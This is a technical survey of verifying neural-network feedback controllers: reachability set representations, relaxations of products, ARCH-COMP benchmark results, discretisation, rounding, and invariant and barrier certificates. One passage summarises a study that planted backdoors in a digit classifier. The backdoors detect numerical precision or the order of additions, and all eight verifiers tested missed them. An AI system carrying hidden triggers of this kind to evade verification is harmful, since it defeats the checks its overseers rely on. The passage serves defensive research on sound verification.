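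Polynomial zonotopes have a similar problem with the number of generators. In Kochdumper and Althoff's construction, a quadratic operation on a set with $h$ dependent generators produces $h^2$ generators before like terms are combined. Ten generators can become 100 after one operation and 10,000 after two. Order reduction limits this growth by enclosing some of the generators in a simpler set, which again discards dependence.

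Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each neuron by a quadratic function and add an interval for the error. For a ReLU whose input lies in $[-1,1]$, this interval has width 0.25 with the quadratic $(z+1)^2/4$, compared with 0.5 for the best straight line. But every layer can double the polynomial's degree, so they recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network.

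Hybrid zonotopes avoid polynomials by adding factors that can only be −1 or 1. Zhang and Xu (2026) use them in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* to represent the reachable sets of closed-loop ReLU networks exactly. The plants in that paper are also ReLU networks, so the method does not have to handle products of state variables.

### Shrink wrapping

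Shrink wrapping moves a large remainder back into the polynomial. The new set must contain the old one, so it may be larger at first, but the verifier can again track all of it symbolically. The simplest version computes an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ for each state variable and replaces its Taylor model with

$$\frac{l_i + u_i}{2} + \frac{u_i - l_i}{2}\,s_i,\qquad s_i \in [-1,1].$$

For $w$ in $[-0.1, 0.35]$, this gives $0.125 + 0.225s$. The remainder is now zero, and later products can use $s$ as a shared factor. However, the new formula drops $w$'s dependence on $a$, and doing this for every state variable encloses the whole set in a box.

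Boxes fit worse in high dimensions. The smallest box around a disc has 1.27 times the disc's area, but the smallest box around a 12-dimensional ball has about 3,000 times the ball's volume. More advanced versions of shrink wrapping use the polynomial's derivatives to keep a tighter shape, but according to Le and colleagues, all existing versions lose much more accuracy as the number of variables grows.

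The verifier can instead keep the polynomial and replace only the remainder with a new variable $s$. The Taylor model of $w$ becomes $0.25 - 0.25a^2 + 0.1s$, which has the same range. This adds no looseness, but each use adds variables, and the verifier must eventually remove them by moving the terms that contain them back into a remainder.

Le and colleagues use this technique for controllers that compute their output with gradient descent instead of a neural network. Their analysis tracks the planned future controls as well as the physical state, for a total of 14 variables for a planar quadcopter and 10 for a cart-pole. They apply shrink wrapping separately to the physical state and the planned controls, so that neither operation has to enclose all the variables at once. They also keep the remainders of predicted states as temporary variables.

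The two techniques together gave the tightest sets on both systems over five seconds, or 50 control steps. On the cart-pole, the bounds diverged after the cart reversed direction unless the analysis used both. But the starting sets were tiny. The quadcopter's two position coordinates each started in an interval 0.00002 metres wide, and all other variables were fixed. Even so, the computation took 71 minutes for the quadcopter and 5.4 hours for the cart-pole.

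### Taylor models with CROWN bounds

Linear bound propagation works well for networks, and Taylor models suit plants that follow differential equations. Earlier tools that combine the two usually convert the Taylor model to intervals before analysing the network, which discards the relations between state variables. DiffReach (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*) keeps the linear relations.

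A linear Taylor model $c + Az + I$ amounts to a lower and an upper linear bound with the same slope, so Shen and Chou require the CROWN bounds on the network to share a slope too. For a network input $c + Az + r$, where $r$ can be any value in the remainder, they bound the network as a function of both $z$ and $r$, then move the part that depends on $r$ into the new remainder. The output is another linear Taylor model in the original variables $z$, which the plant calculation can use.

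DiffReach keeps every Taylor model at a fixed size so that a graphics processor can analyse many sets at once. Each model has linear terms and, optionally, terms that multiply a variable by time. The quadratic part of a product of two state variables fits neither form, so it goes into the remainder. In the running example, DiffReach would keep only an interval for $w$, because the linear terms in $a$ cancel. Its advantage over interval methods therefore comes from keeping linear relations. For a product of independent factors, its gap is no smaller than McCormick's.

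Shen and Chou ran two comparisons on 128 random starting sets over a horizon of 10. For a discrete-time model, a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because it propagated bounds jointly through all the steps. For the differential equations of a quadrotor, the interval tool immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95% of them had infinite volume because the numbers overflowed. Splitting each starting set into 64 parts did not remove most of this looseness.

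The fixed size also helped with larger systems. Shen and Chou analysed six quadrotors, coupled as if by springs, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The calculation for all 72 state variables took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one quadrotor. In the position variables, the computed sets averaged 1.37 times the size of sets estimated from 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulation misses some reachable states, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

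A ten-joint arm with 40 state variables was harder. Over one second, the computed ranges for the horizontal and vertical position of the arm's tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the simulated ones. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 but increased the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

The longest runs tested two kinds of quadrotor model: a network that predicts position under a fixed sequence of actions, and a closed loop with a neural controller and the quadrotor's differential equations. The table gives the median ratio of computed to simulated volume as the horizon grows to five times its original length.

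| Model | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicting position | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Closed loop, no splitting | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.6 |
| Closed loop, 8 parts | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

The closed-loop results are worse than the table suggests, because the medians leave out every run with infinite computed volume, which made up 42% of runs without splitting and 24% with it. The quadrotor's equations contain many products, but the closed loop also has more state variables than the prediction network and runs in continuous time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of products.

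### Relaxing several products together

The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) extends the multiplication behind the McCormick inequalities to other linear constraints, then replaces every product of variables with a new variable. In the running example, it can multiply $x + g \le 1.1$ by $x \ge 0$. With $X$ standing for $x^2$, the result is

$$X + w \le 1.1x.$$

If the relaxation bounds $X$ only by the tangents of $x^2$ at 0 and 1, the largest possible $w$ is 0.55, slightly better than McCormick's 0.6.

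A semidefinite relaxation adds a constraint on all the products at once. Let $G$ stand for $g^2$, and collect the variables in the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x & g\\ x & X & w\\ g & w & G\end{pmatrix}.$$

For true values, $M$ is the vector $(1, x, g)$ multiplied by its own transpose, so $z^{\mathsf T}Mz$ is a square and cannot be negative for any vector $z$. A matrix with this property is positive semidefinite. The relaxation requires $M$ to be positive semidefinite but no longer requires it to come from a single vector. One consequence is $X \ge x^2$, and combining this with the RLT constraint gives

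$$w \le 1.1x - x^2 \le 0.3025,$$

which is the exact maximum.

Combining RLT with the semidefinite constraint excludes the point $x = g = w = 0.5$. The McCormick inequalities allow this point because it lies halfway between $x = g = 0$, where the product is 0, and $x = g = 1$, where the product is 1. Both of those points violate the constraint on $x + g$, but their average satisfies it. RLT alone allows the point with $X = 0$, and the semidefinite constraint alone allows it with $X = G = 0.5$. Together they limit $w$ to 0.30 at $x = 0.5$.

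Joint relaxations can help even when the variables range over a full box. In the quadrotor model that Shen and Chou use, the equations for the three rotation rates $p$, $q$ and $r$ contain the products $qr$, $pr$ and $pq$. If each rate is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, separate McCormick envelopes allow all three products to be 0 at the centre, where $p = q = r = 0.5$.

The semidefinite constraint rules this out. It requires the relaxed value of $(p+q+r)^2$ to be at least $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The three squares contribute at most 0.5 each, so the products must add up to at least 0.375. RLT can do better by multiplying three limits at a time. Adding $pqr \ge 0$ to $(1-p)(1-q)(1-r) \ge 0$ gives

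$$pq + pr + qr \ge p + q + r - 1,$$

which is 0.5 at the centre. No convex relaxation can give a higher lower bound there.

This gain matters only if the verifier bounds a quantity that combines several of the products, such as the output of a network that takes all three rates as input, because the envelope of a single product is already its convex hull.

Over long horizons, the matrix becomes very large because it has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ distinct entries for $N$ variables. A one-shot problem for 50 steps of the unicycle has 200 state variables, excluding the initial state, so the matrix has 20,301 distinct entries even without variables for the neurons. RLT also grows quadratically with the number of constraints, so 100 linear constraints form 5,050 pairs, including each constraint with itself.

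### Doubly non-negative relaxations for ReLU networks

A ReLU network can be written with products too. Write a neuron's input as $\lambda^+ - \lambda^-$, where both parts are at least zero and

$$\lambda^+\lambda^- = 0.$$

At least one part must then be zero, so $\lambda^+$ equals the ReLU's output. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) collects these variables and their products in a matrix like $M$. A doubly non-negative relaxation requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and every entry to be at least zero. Every true product satisfies the extra condition on the entries because all the variables are non-negative.

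Without the disturbance, the running example has $x, g \ge 0$ and $x + g = 1$. The semidefinite condition and the multiplied equation together then give the exact upper bound on $w$, 0.25, and the entrywise condition gives the exact lower bound, 0.

Solving the relaxation directly takes too much memory for large networks, and the standard solver ran out even on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with $YY^{\mathsf T}$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables but makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum. Using that value as a lower bound could lead to a false safety proof, so a separate calculation must first certify that the minimum is global.

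Zhang and colleagues tested 100 random networks with two inputs, one output and a hidden layer of 10 neurons. Their method found the exact bound in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation left significant gaps. On wider and deeper networks, it reached the relaxation's global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's size. No wrong answer passed the certification, but certifying requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original one. The faster method is therefore not yet a complete verifier for large networks.

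None of these experiments includes a plant or repeated control steps, so they do not show how the relaxation performs in a closed loop. Semidefinite methods without the entrywise condition exist for neural feedback loops, including the one that Everett, Habibi and colleagues compared with their faster linear method. The doubly non-negative matrix could in principle also include the plant's products, since it has an entry for every pair of variables. But in a one-shot analysis, doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the number of entries.

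## What can current tools verify on shared benchmarks?

The ARCH competition tests several tools on the same plants, controllers and specifications, whereas developers usually test a new method on problems they have chosen themselves. It has included a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks.

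### Systems and rules

All but one of the plants follow differential equations. The network reads the state at fixed intervals, called control steps, and holds its output constant during each one. Each specification requires the state to avoid an unsafe region, reach a goal, or do both.

| Benchmark | State variables | Initial widths | Control steps | Products in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
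| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 20 and 1 in position, 0.2 in speed | 50 | Squared speeds |
| TORA | 4 | 0.1, or 0.02 to 0.03 | 20 or 10 | None |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 50 | Speed × cosine or sine |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | 4 feet in altitude | 10 | None |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | 20 | None |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 20 | Many, and a quotient |
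| Airplane | 12 | 1 in six variables | 20 | Many |
| Attitude | 6 | 0.01 | 30 | Almost every term |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.8 in six variables | 50 | Many |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 m in position, 0.56 m/s in speed | 40 | None |
| Navigation | 4 | 0.2 in position | 30 | Speed × cosine or sine |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 500 | Control × cosine |

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Each team picks its own settings for every benchmark, and all tools run on the same server. The developers write up the results together and do not rank the tools. They also warn that the choice of benchmarks was a compromise and may suit some tools better than others.

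### Results in 2026

The next table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid controller) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh controller) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
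| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Inconclusive | 67 | 825 | – |
| Attitude | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Inconclusive | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Inconclusive | – | Inconclusive | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | Not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
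| CartPole | 227, smaller initial set | Inconclusive | – | – |

The table omits VerticalCAS and two instances whose specifications are false: the airplane and the double pendulum with the "more robust" controller. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in both of these instances.

CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. It was also the only tool to prove the CartPole property, but only after every width of the initial state set was shrunk to 40% of the original, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume.

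CROWN-Reach completed the most proofs from the full initial sets, 11 to CORA's 10. It often split those sets into boxes, using 1,024 for the quadrotor, 640 for navigation with the standard controller and 225 for the double pendulum. Sasaki and colleagues report its inconclusive CartPole result under "Balancing", which seems to be the same benchmark.

JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models and the network's outputs with zonotopes. It split the initial set into 21 boxes for the unicycle and 240 for the TORA safety property. On the quadrotor, it succeeded only after the initial range of each of the six uncertain variables was reduced from a width of 0.8 to 0.008, which divides the volume of starting states by a trillion.

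The immrax results are for a slightly different problem, because the tool assumes that the network updates its output continuously. Under this assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, since a simulated trajectory has not entered the safe range after 0.5 seconds. For Attitude, Sasaki and colleagues list the property as violated in their table but describe a successful proof in the text.

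In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) tested the previous year's four tools and NNV on the same 12 benchmarks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the verdicts of the four returning tools are essentially the same in both years. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach's time fell from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum, from 232 to 66 seconds on the TORA safety property, and from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle. CORA's and CROWN-Reach's times for the quadrotor changed by 10% or less.

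### Are the benchmarks with products the hard ones?

Products in the dynamics do not by themselves predict how hard a benchmark is to verify. Attitude's dynamics consist almost entirely of products, yet three tools verified it in 3 to 7 seconds. Its initial widths are all 0.01, so the McCormick gap for a product of two state variables starts at $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The unicycle also starts from a tiny box. TORA has no products, but JuliaReach needed more than ten times as many boxes for TORA's safety property as for the unicycle.

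The quadrotor fits the expected pattern better. It has many products, wide initial ranges and 50 control steps, and it took CROWN-Reach nearly an hour. But it also has three times as many state variables as the unicycle, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the products.

Spacecraft docking has linear dynamics and remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear specification, which requires

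$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2}\ \le\ 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2},$$

where $(s_x, s_y)$ is the position relative to the target spacecraft in metres. The margin is also extremely small. At the nearest starting corner, where both coordinates are 70 metres, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s. A bound that is 2% too high in the first second is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach verified the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the fastest start to 0.198 m/s. The specification is not the only obstacle, though, because CORA's computed set grew out of control over the 40 steps while the simulated trajectories looked stable.

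Sasaki and colleagues suspect that CartPole is hard to verify because of its frequent control steps, rather than its product of the control and a cosine. The network acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, ten times as many steps as in any other benchmark. The proof must also show that position, angle and angular speed are all within 0.001 of zero after 8 seconds. From the full initial set, this requires the position range to become a hundred times narrower.

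Navigation is the best-controlled comparison in the suite because its two controllers have the same layer sizes and share the same plant, initial set and horizon. The designers trained the robust controller on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. The plant multiplies speed by the cosine of heading with either controller, so a controller's training can affect verification time far more than the presence of such a product in the plant.

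### A comparison in discrete time

The competition does not include CLIPPER, OvertPoly or OVERTVerify, the tool built on OVERT's bounds. Akinwande and colleagues, who developed CLIPPER and OvertPoly, ran their own comparison on 12 instances from the 2025 suite. These cover nine of the suite's 12 benchmarks, all but VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole. They replaced each differential equation with Euler steps, as in the discrete-time unicycle model. Each step assumes that the state keeps changing at the rate it had when the step began.

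CLIPPER solved 10 instances, more than any other tool, but "solved" includes computing reachable sets for four instances whose specifications are false in discrete time. The following table counts these separately from the proofs, based on the paper's results.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Sets computed for false specifications | Unsupported instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
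| CORA | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only proofs count, CLIPPER solved one more instance (Attitude) than CORA. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved every instance they support. They do not support the other eight. Seven of these have sigmoid or tanh controllers, which the tools' mixed-integer encodings cannot represent, and the eighth, the airplane, is too large for them.

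On the 50-step unicycle benchmark, CORA took 13.3 seconds, CLIPPER 79.1, OvertPoly 3,941 and OVERTVerify 16,348. The other two tools were inconclusive. CORA computed the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. None of the six tools reached a conclusive result on the quadrotor or spacecraft docking benchmarks.

To make the comparison fair, Akinwande and colleagues checked every setting against the values each tool's developers had used in the competition, and recomputed CORA's results with its benchmark-specific settings. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they replaced its integration method with the Euler step. In this form it proved one property, whereas in the competition it verified the unicycle in 10.5 seconds and also handled cruise control, navigation and the quadrotor. CORA proved Attitude and the quadrotor in continuous time but not in this discrete-time comparison.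 These differences may come from the adaptation, the changed dynamics, or both, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the continuous-time tools perform in normal use.

One instance cannot be correct as described. For the TORA safety property, the paper lists a time step of one second and requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. The cart's position after three Euler steps is then

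$$x_1(3) = 2x_2(0) - 2x_1(0) + 0.2\sin x_3(0) + 0.1\sin x_3(1).$$

Since $x_1(0)$ is at least 0.6 and $x_2(0)$ is at most −0.6, this is below −2.3 whatever the controller does. Yet five tools are listed as proving the property. All five are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so they probably used a shorter time step than the one listed, in which case their 20 steps cover less than the stated 20 seconds.

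### What the results show about long horizons

Both sets of results show that proofs over 50 control steps are practical for some plants with products. They are much weaker evidence that such proofs are practical for large regions of starting states. Covering a one-metre square of starting positions, with headings and speeds that each span 0.5, would take a million boxes the size of the unicycle's initial one. If each box took 8 seconds, the proof would take about three months on one machine. Larger boxes might work in some places, but the competition does not test this.

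A long horizon is also not necessarily hard to verify if the controller pulls neighbouring trajectories together. CORA's CartPole proof covers 500 steps, while its docking analysis failed within 40. The benchmarks differ in horizon, width of the initial set, number of state variables, controller and safety margin, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. The tools also differ in programming language, set representation and amount of tuning. An experiment to measure the effect of horizon would use the same plant and controller throughout and vary the number of steps and the initial width separately.

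Larger networks can shorten the feasible horizon considerably. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking benchmark from Cai, Fan and Bak with a linear plant and a convolutional network that processes a generated image of the road. The original method could analyze at most three control steps together, and it left 38.7% of the state space neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

### Discretisation error

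A proof about Euler steps does not automatically apply to the differential equation. TORA's two reach properties and the single pendulum's property are false in the discrete-time comparison, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved them in continuous time.

In TORA, the cart would be an undamped oscillator without its weak coupling to the rotating mass, so its true amplitude would stay constant. An Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Ten steps of the listed 0.5 seconds multiply it by about 3.05, and the cart misses the goal in the discretized model. Discretization error could also make an unsafe system appear safe, and a discrete-time proof would then certify it.

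For each state variable, the exact change over one step is

$$x(t+\delta) = x(t) + \delta\,\dot x(t) + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\ddot x(s)$$

for some time $s$ within the step. Euler's method drops the last term. A car that drives at 1.5 m/s and turns at 0.2 radians per second has a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s², so with the unicycle's step of 0.2 seconds each step misplaces it by about 0.006 metres. If all 50 errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 0.3 metres, while the goal allows $y$ to deviate by only 0.2. A verifier can account for this by adding a disturbance of up to $\delta\,|\ddot x|/2$ to each rate of change, here about 0.03. The enlarged model covers the sampling instants, but the motion between them needs a separate bound.

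Continuous-time tools such as CORA enclose the solution of the differential equation directly, which avoids both problems.

### Model error

Every proof also depends on assumptions about the plant and its surroundings. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed a rule instead of analysing all combinations. The rule always picks either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, both tools proved safety under the middle choice and found a violation under the worst choice. A proof for the middle choice therefore does not establish safety for a pilot who reacts differently.

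Assumptions can also narrow a proof in ways that are easy to miss. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes with one fixed command, so the proof does not cover harder braking. JuliaReach treats the unicycle's disturbance as an unknown constant, while the discrete-time comparison lets it change at every step. The airplane model does not calculate aerodynamic forces from the aircraft's motion. Larger disturbances in a model can cover some of these errors, but they widen the computed set at every step.

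### Floating-point rounding

Most verifiers treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, but computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can correctly bound the exact function and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. Computing the bounds with careful rounding does not fix this, because the bounds still describe the exact function.

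They demonstrated the problem by planting backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. The added neurons compute sums like the one above to detect the numerical precision or the order of additions, then change the network's behavior. One modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers tested missed the precision backdoor, including β-CROWN, which belongs to the same family as the network bounds in CROWN-Reach. All eight also missed the hardest of the three backdoors that respond to the order of additions, although that backdoor did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware settings tested.

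These experiments used deliberately manipulated image classifiers. They do not show that ordinary controllers behave unsafely because of rounding, and they did not test any closed-loop tool. Rounding can still matter when a proof assumes very small disturbances. The unicycle's control is the network's output minus 20, so the output is about 20 when the control is near zero. For a sum in any order, a standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about $6\times10^{-8}$ times the number of terms times the sum of their absolute values. With 500 neurons, that is at least

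$$500 \times 6\times10^{-8} \times 20 = 6\times10^{-4},$$

which is six times the disturbance that the benchmark allows. The actual error is usually much smaller, but a proof that claims to cover the deployed controller has to allow for the worst case. A verifier could do so by enlarging the disturbance. This would also guard against the planted backdoors, because their huge weights would make the rounding bound too large for a proof to succeed.

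Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. For example, if the deployed network always adds its terms in one known order, interval bounds computed in that order and precision cover its output.

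## Can safety be proved without a fixed horizon?

All the competition proofs cover a fixed number of control steps, at most 500, but some safety requirements have no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which must be safe however long the trip is. A proof for unlimited time usually rests on an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside.

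### Replacing many steps with one

Suppose that the unsafe set $A$ does not change over time, and that a set $S$ meets three conditions:

- $S$ contains the initial set $I$.
- $S$ does not intersect $A$.
- From every state in $S$, under every allowed disturbance, the next state is also in $S$.

The loop then starts in $S$ and stays there at every step, so it is safe forever. The verifier analyses only one step, so errors cannot compound across steps. However, it must analyse that step over a much wider region, because $S$ must contain every state the loop visits.

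In the loop $x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,u + \varepsilon$, with $u = -x$ and a disturbance $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.1 in magnitude, the interval $[-r, r]$ maps to $[-0.5r - 0.1,\ 0.5r + 0.1]$, so it is invariant whenever $r \ge 0.2$. If the verifier bounds the control separately from the state, it computes an upper bound of $1.5r + 0.1$, which is larger than $r$ for every $r$. Losing the dependence of the control on the state can therefore make an invariance proof fail, even though the proof covers only one step.

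A loop may be safe even if a candidate set turns out not to be invariant. In the earlier example of a plant that rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, the state's distance from the origin never changes, so any disc around the origin is invariant, but no axis-aligned box is. After one step, the smallest box around the rotated set has sides at least $\sqrt2$ times the shorter side of the original box, so it cannot fit inside the original. A verifier that tries only boxes therefore cannot prove this loop safe.

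### A reachable set that returns

Recursive analysis can find an invariant set on its own. Suppose the computed set at step $k$ lies inside the one at an earlier step $j$. Then the union

$$\hat R_j \cup \hat R_{j+1} \cup \dots \cup \hat R_{k-1}$$

is invariant, because the successors of each set lie in the next one and the successors of the last set lie in $\hat R_k$, which is inside $\hat R_j$. If no computed set up to step $k-1$ intersects the unsafe region, the loop is safe forever.

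*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) found an invariant set in this way for a unicycle model of a car without disturbances, in which the network sets the speed and turning rate directly. The box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the car can never leave the step-22 box. That box is about 5.5 wide in $x$ and 1.0 in $y$, while the goal region is 1 wide in both directions. The result therefore proves that the car stays near the goal forever, but not that it stays inside the goal region.

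With one-shot sets, containment of a later set in an earlier one does not by itself prove safety for all future steps. The one-shot set for step $k$ covers every state reachable from $I$ in $k$ steps, but the box for step $j$ may also contain unreachable states whose successors lie elsewhere. The verifier can instead start a new one-shot analysis from $\hat R_j$. If it proves that all states are back inside $\hat R_j$ after $m$ steps, and that the sets in between are safe, the loop is safe from then on. For the rotating square, $m = 8$ works, whereas the recursive boxes grow without limit.

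### No algorithm works for every loop

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide for every neural feedback loop whether it ever reaches a given target set. This holds even for a trivial plant that just copies the control input into the state.

Their proof makes the network imitate a two-counter machine. This is a program with two whole-number counters and instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they ever stop. The loop's three state variables are the current line number $n$ and the two counters, and each control step carries out one instruction. To detect whether the program is at line $\ell$, for example, ReLUs can compute

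$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(n-\ell+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-\ell)\big),$$

which is 1 at $n = \ell$ and 0 at every other whole number. The loop reaches the last line exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for the reachability problem would also solve the halting problem. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop has a single starting state.

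The theorem does not rule out proofs for particular loops. With a linear plant and a ReLU network, questions about a fixed horizon are still decidable, since each step turns a polyhedron into finitely many polyhedra. For a wider class of plants, including those that switch between linear maps, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a search will eventually find any violation that exists. The search may run forever if the loop is safe.

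The theorem implies that, for ReLU networks with linear plants, some safe loops have no invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. A computer could list every such set and check each one. If every safe loop had such an invariant, running this search alongside the search for violations would always give an answer, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem's construction uses counters that can grow without limit, so it is weak evidence about the loops that engineers build.

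### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers often define an invariant set through a function. A barrier function $B$ is negative at every unsafe state, and the candidate set $C$ contains all states where $B(x) \ge 0$. In continuous time, with $\dot x = f(x, u(x))$, the chain rule gives the rate at which $B$ changes along a trajectory as $\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u(x))$. The barrier condition is

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u(x)) \ge -\alpha\,B(x)$$

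for some $\alpha > 0$. It allows $B$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. To see why this is enough, multiply $B$ by $e^{\alpha t}$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}B(x(t))\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\nabla B\cdot f + \alpha B\big) \ge 0.$$

Hence $B(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}B(x(0))$, so a trajectory that starts in $C$ never leaves it. The derivation is valid if the condition holds throughout $C$ and slightly beyond its edge.

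The energy-like certificate $V$ from the start of the report is called a Lyapunov function if it is also zero at the goal state and positive elsewhere. Its condition, $\nabla V\cdot f \le -\kappa V$, implies, by the same argument, that $V(x(t)) \le e^{-\kappa t}V(x(0))$. Any set $\{V \le \rho\}$ that lies within the verified region is then invariant. The bound also proves progress towards the goal, because $V$ falls from $V_0$ to $c$ within time $\ln(V_0/c)/\kappa$.

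The set $\{V \le \rho\}$ is usually curved, but the verifier that Li and colleagues describe accepts only boxes. Requiring $V$ to decrease throughout a box around the set can fail even when the certificate is valid. They therefore check only that every state $x$ in the box satisfies either $V(x) > \rho$ or the decrease condition.

For both conditions, the verifier has to relax the products of slopes and dynamics. For $\dot x = -x$ and $V = x^2$, the product is $2x\cdot(-x)$. On an interval of width $h$ centred on the goal, the McCormick upper bound reaches $h^2/2$, although the true maximum is 0. Splitting the interval reduces this error, but the bound stays positive on every piece that contains the goal in its interior.

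A small tolerance avoids this problem. In a discrete-time example, Li and colleagues require

$$V(x(t+1)) < (1-\kappa)\,V(x(t)) + 10^{-6}$$

with $\kappa = 0.1$. This proves that $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$, but not that it falls to zero.

If the certificate is itself a neural network, its gradient is, by the chain rule, a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation function slopes, which vary with the state. Bounding the gradient of a network with three hidden layers takes two rounds of product bounds, and bounding the product of the gradient and the dynamics takes a third.

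### Verifying neural barrier functions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) handles all these products with McCormick planes. The method bounds the slope of each activation function with linear functions, then multiplies the layers together from output to input. For each product, it averages the two lower planes with a mixing parameter $\eta$, as GenBaB does with $\lambda$. It bounds the plant with a first-order Taylor expansion plus an error interval, and uses McCormick planes again for the gradient times the dynamics.

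The result is a linear lower bound on the barrier condition over one region of states, which is a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). If this bound is too low to prove the condition, and the opposite bounds do not prove a violation, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

Vertovec and colleagues tested six systems with two to four state variables. For comparison, they ran dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, on the same networks. Their method certified the conditions over the entire state region in every case.

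| Neurons in hidden layers | Time (s) | Regions examined | dReal time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | Not applicable |
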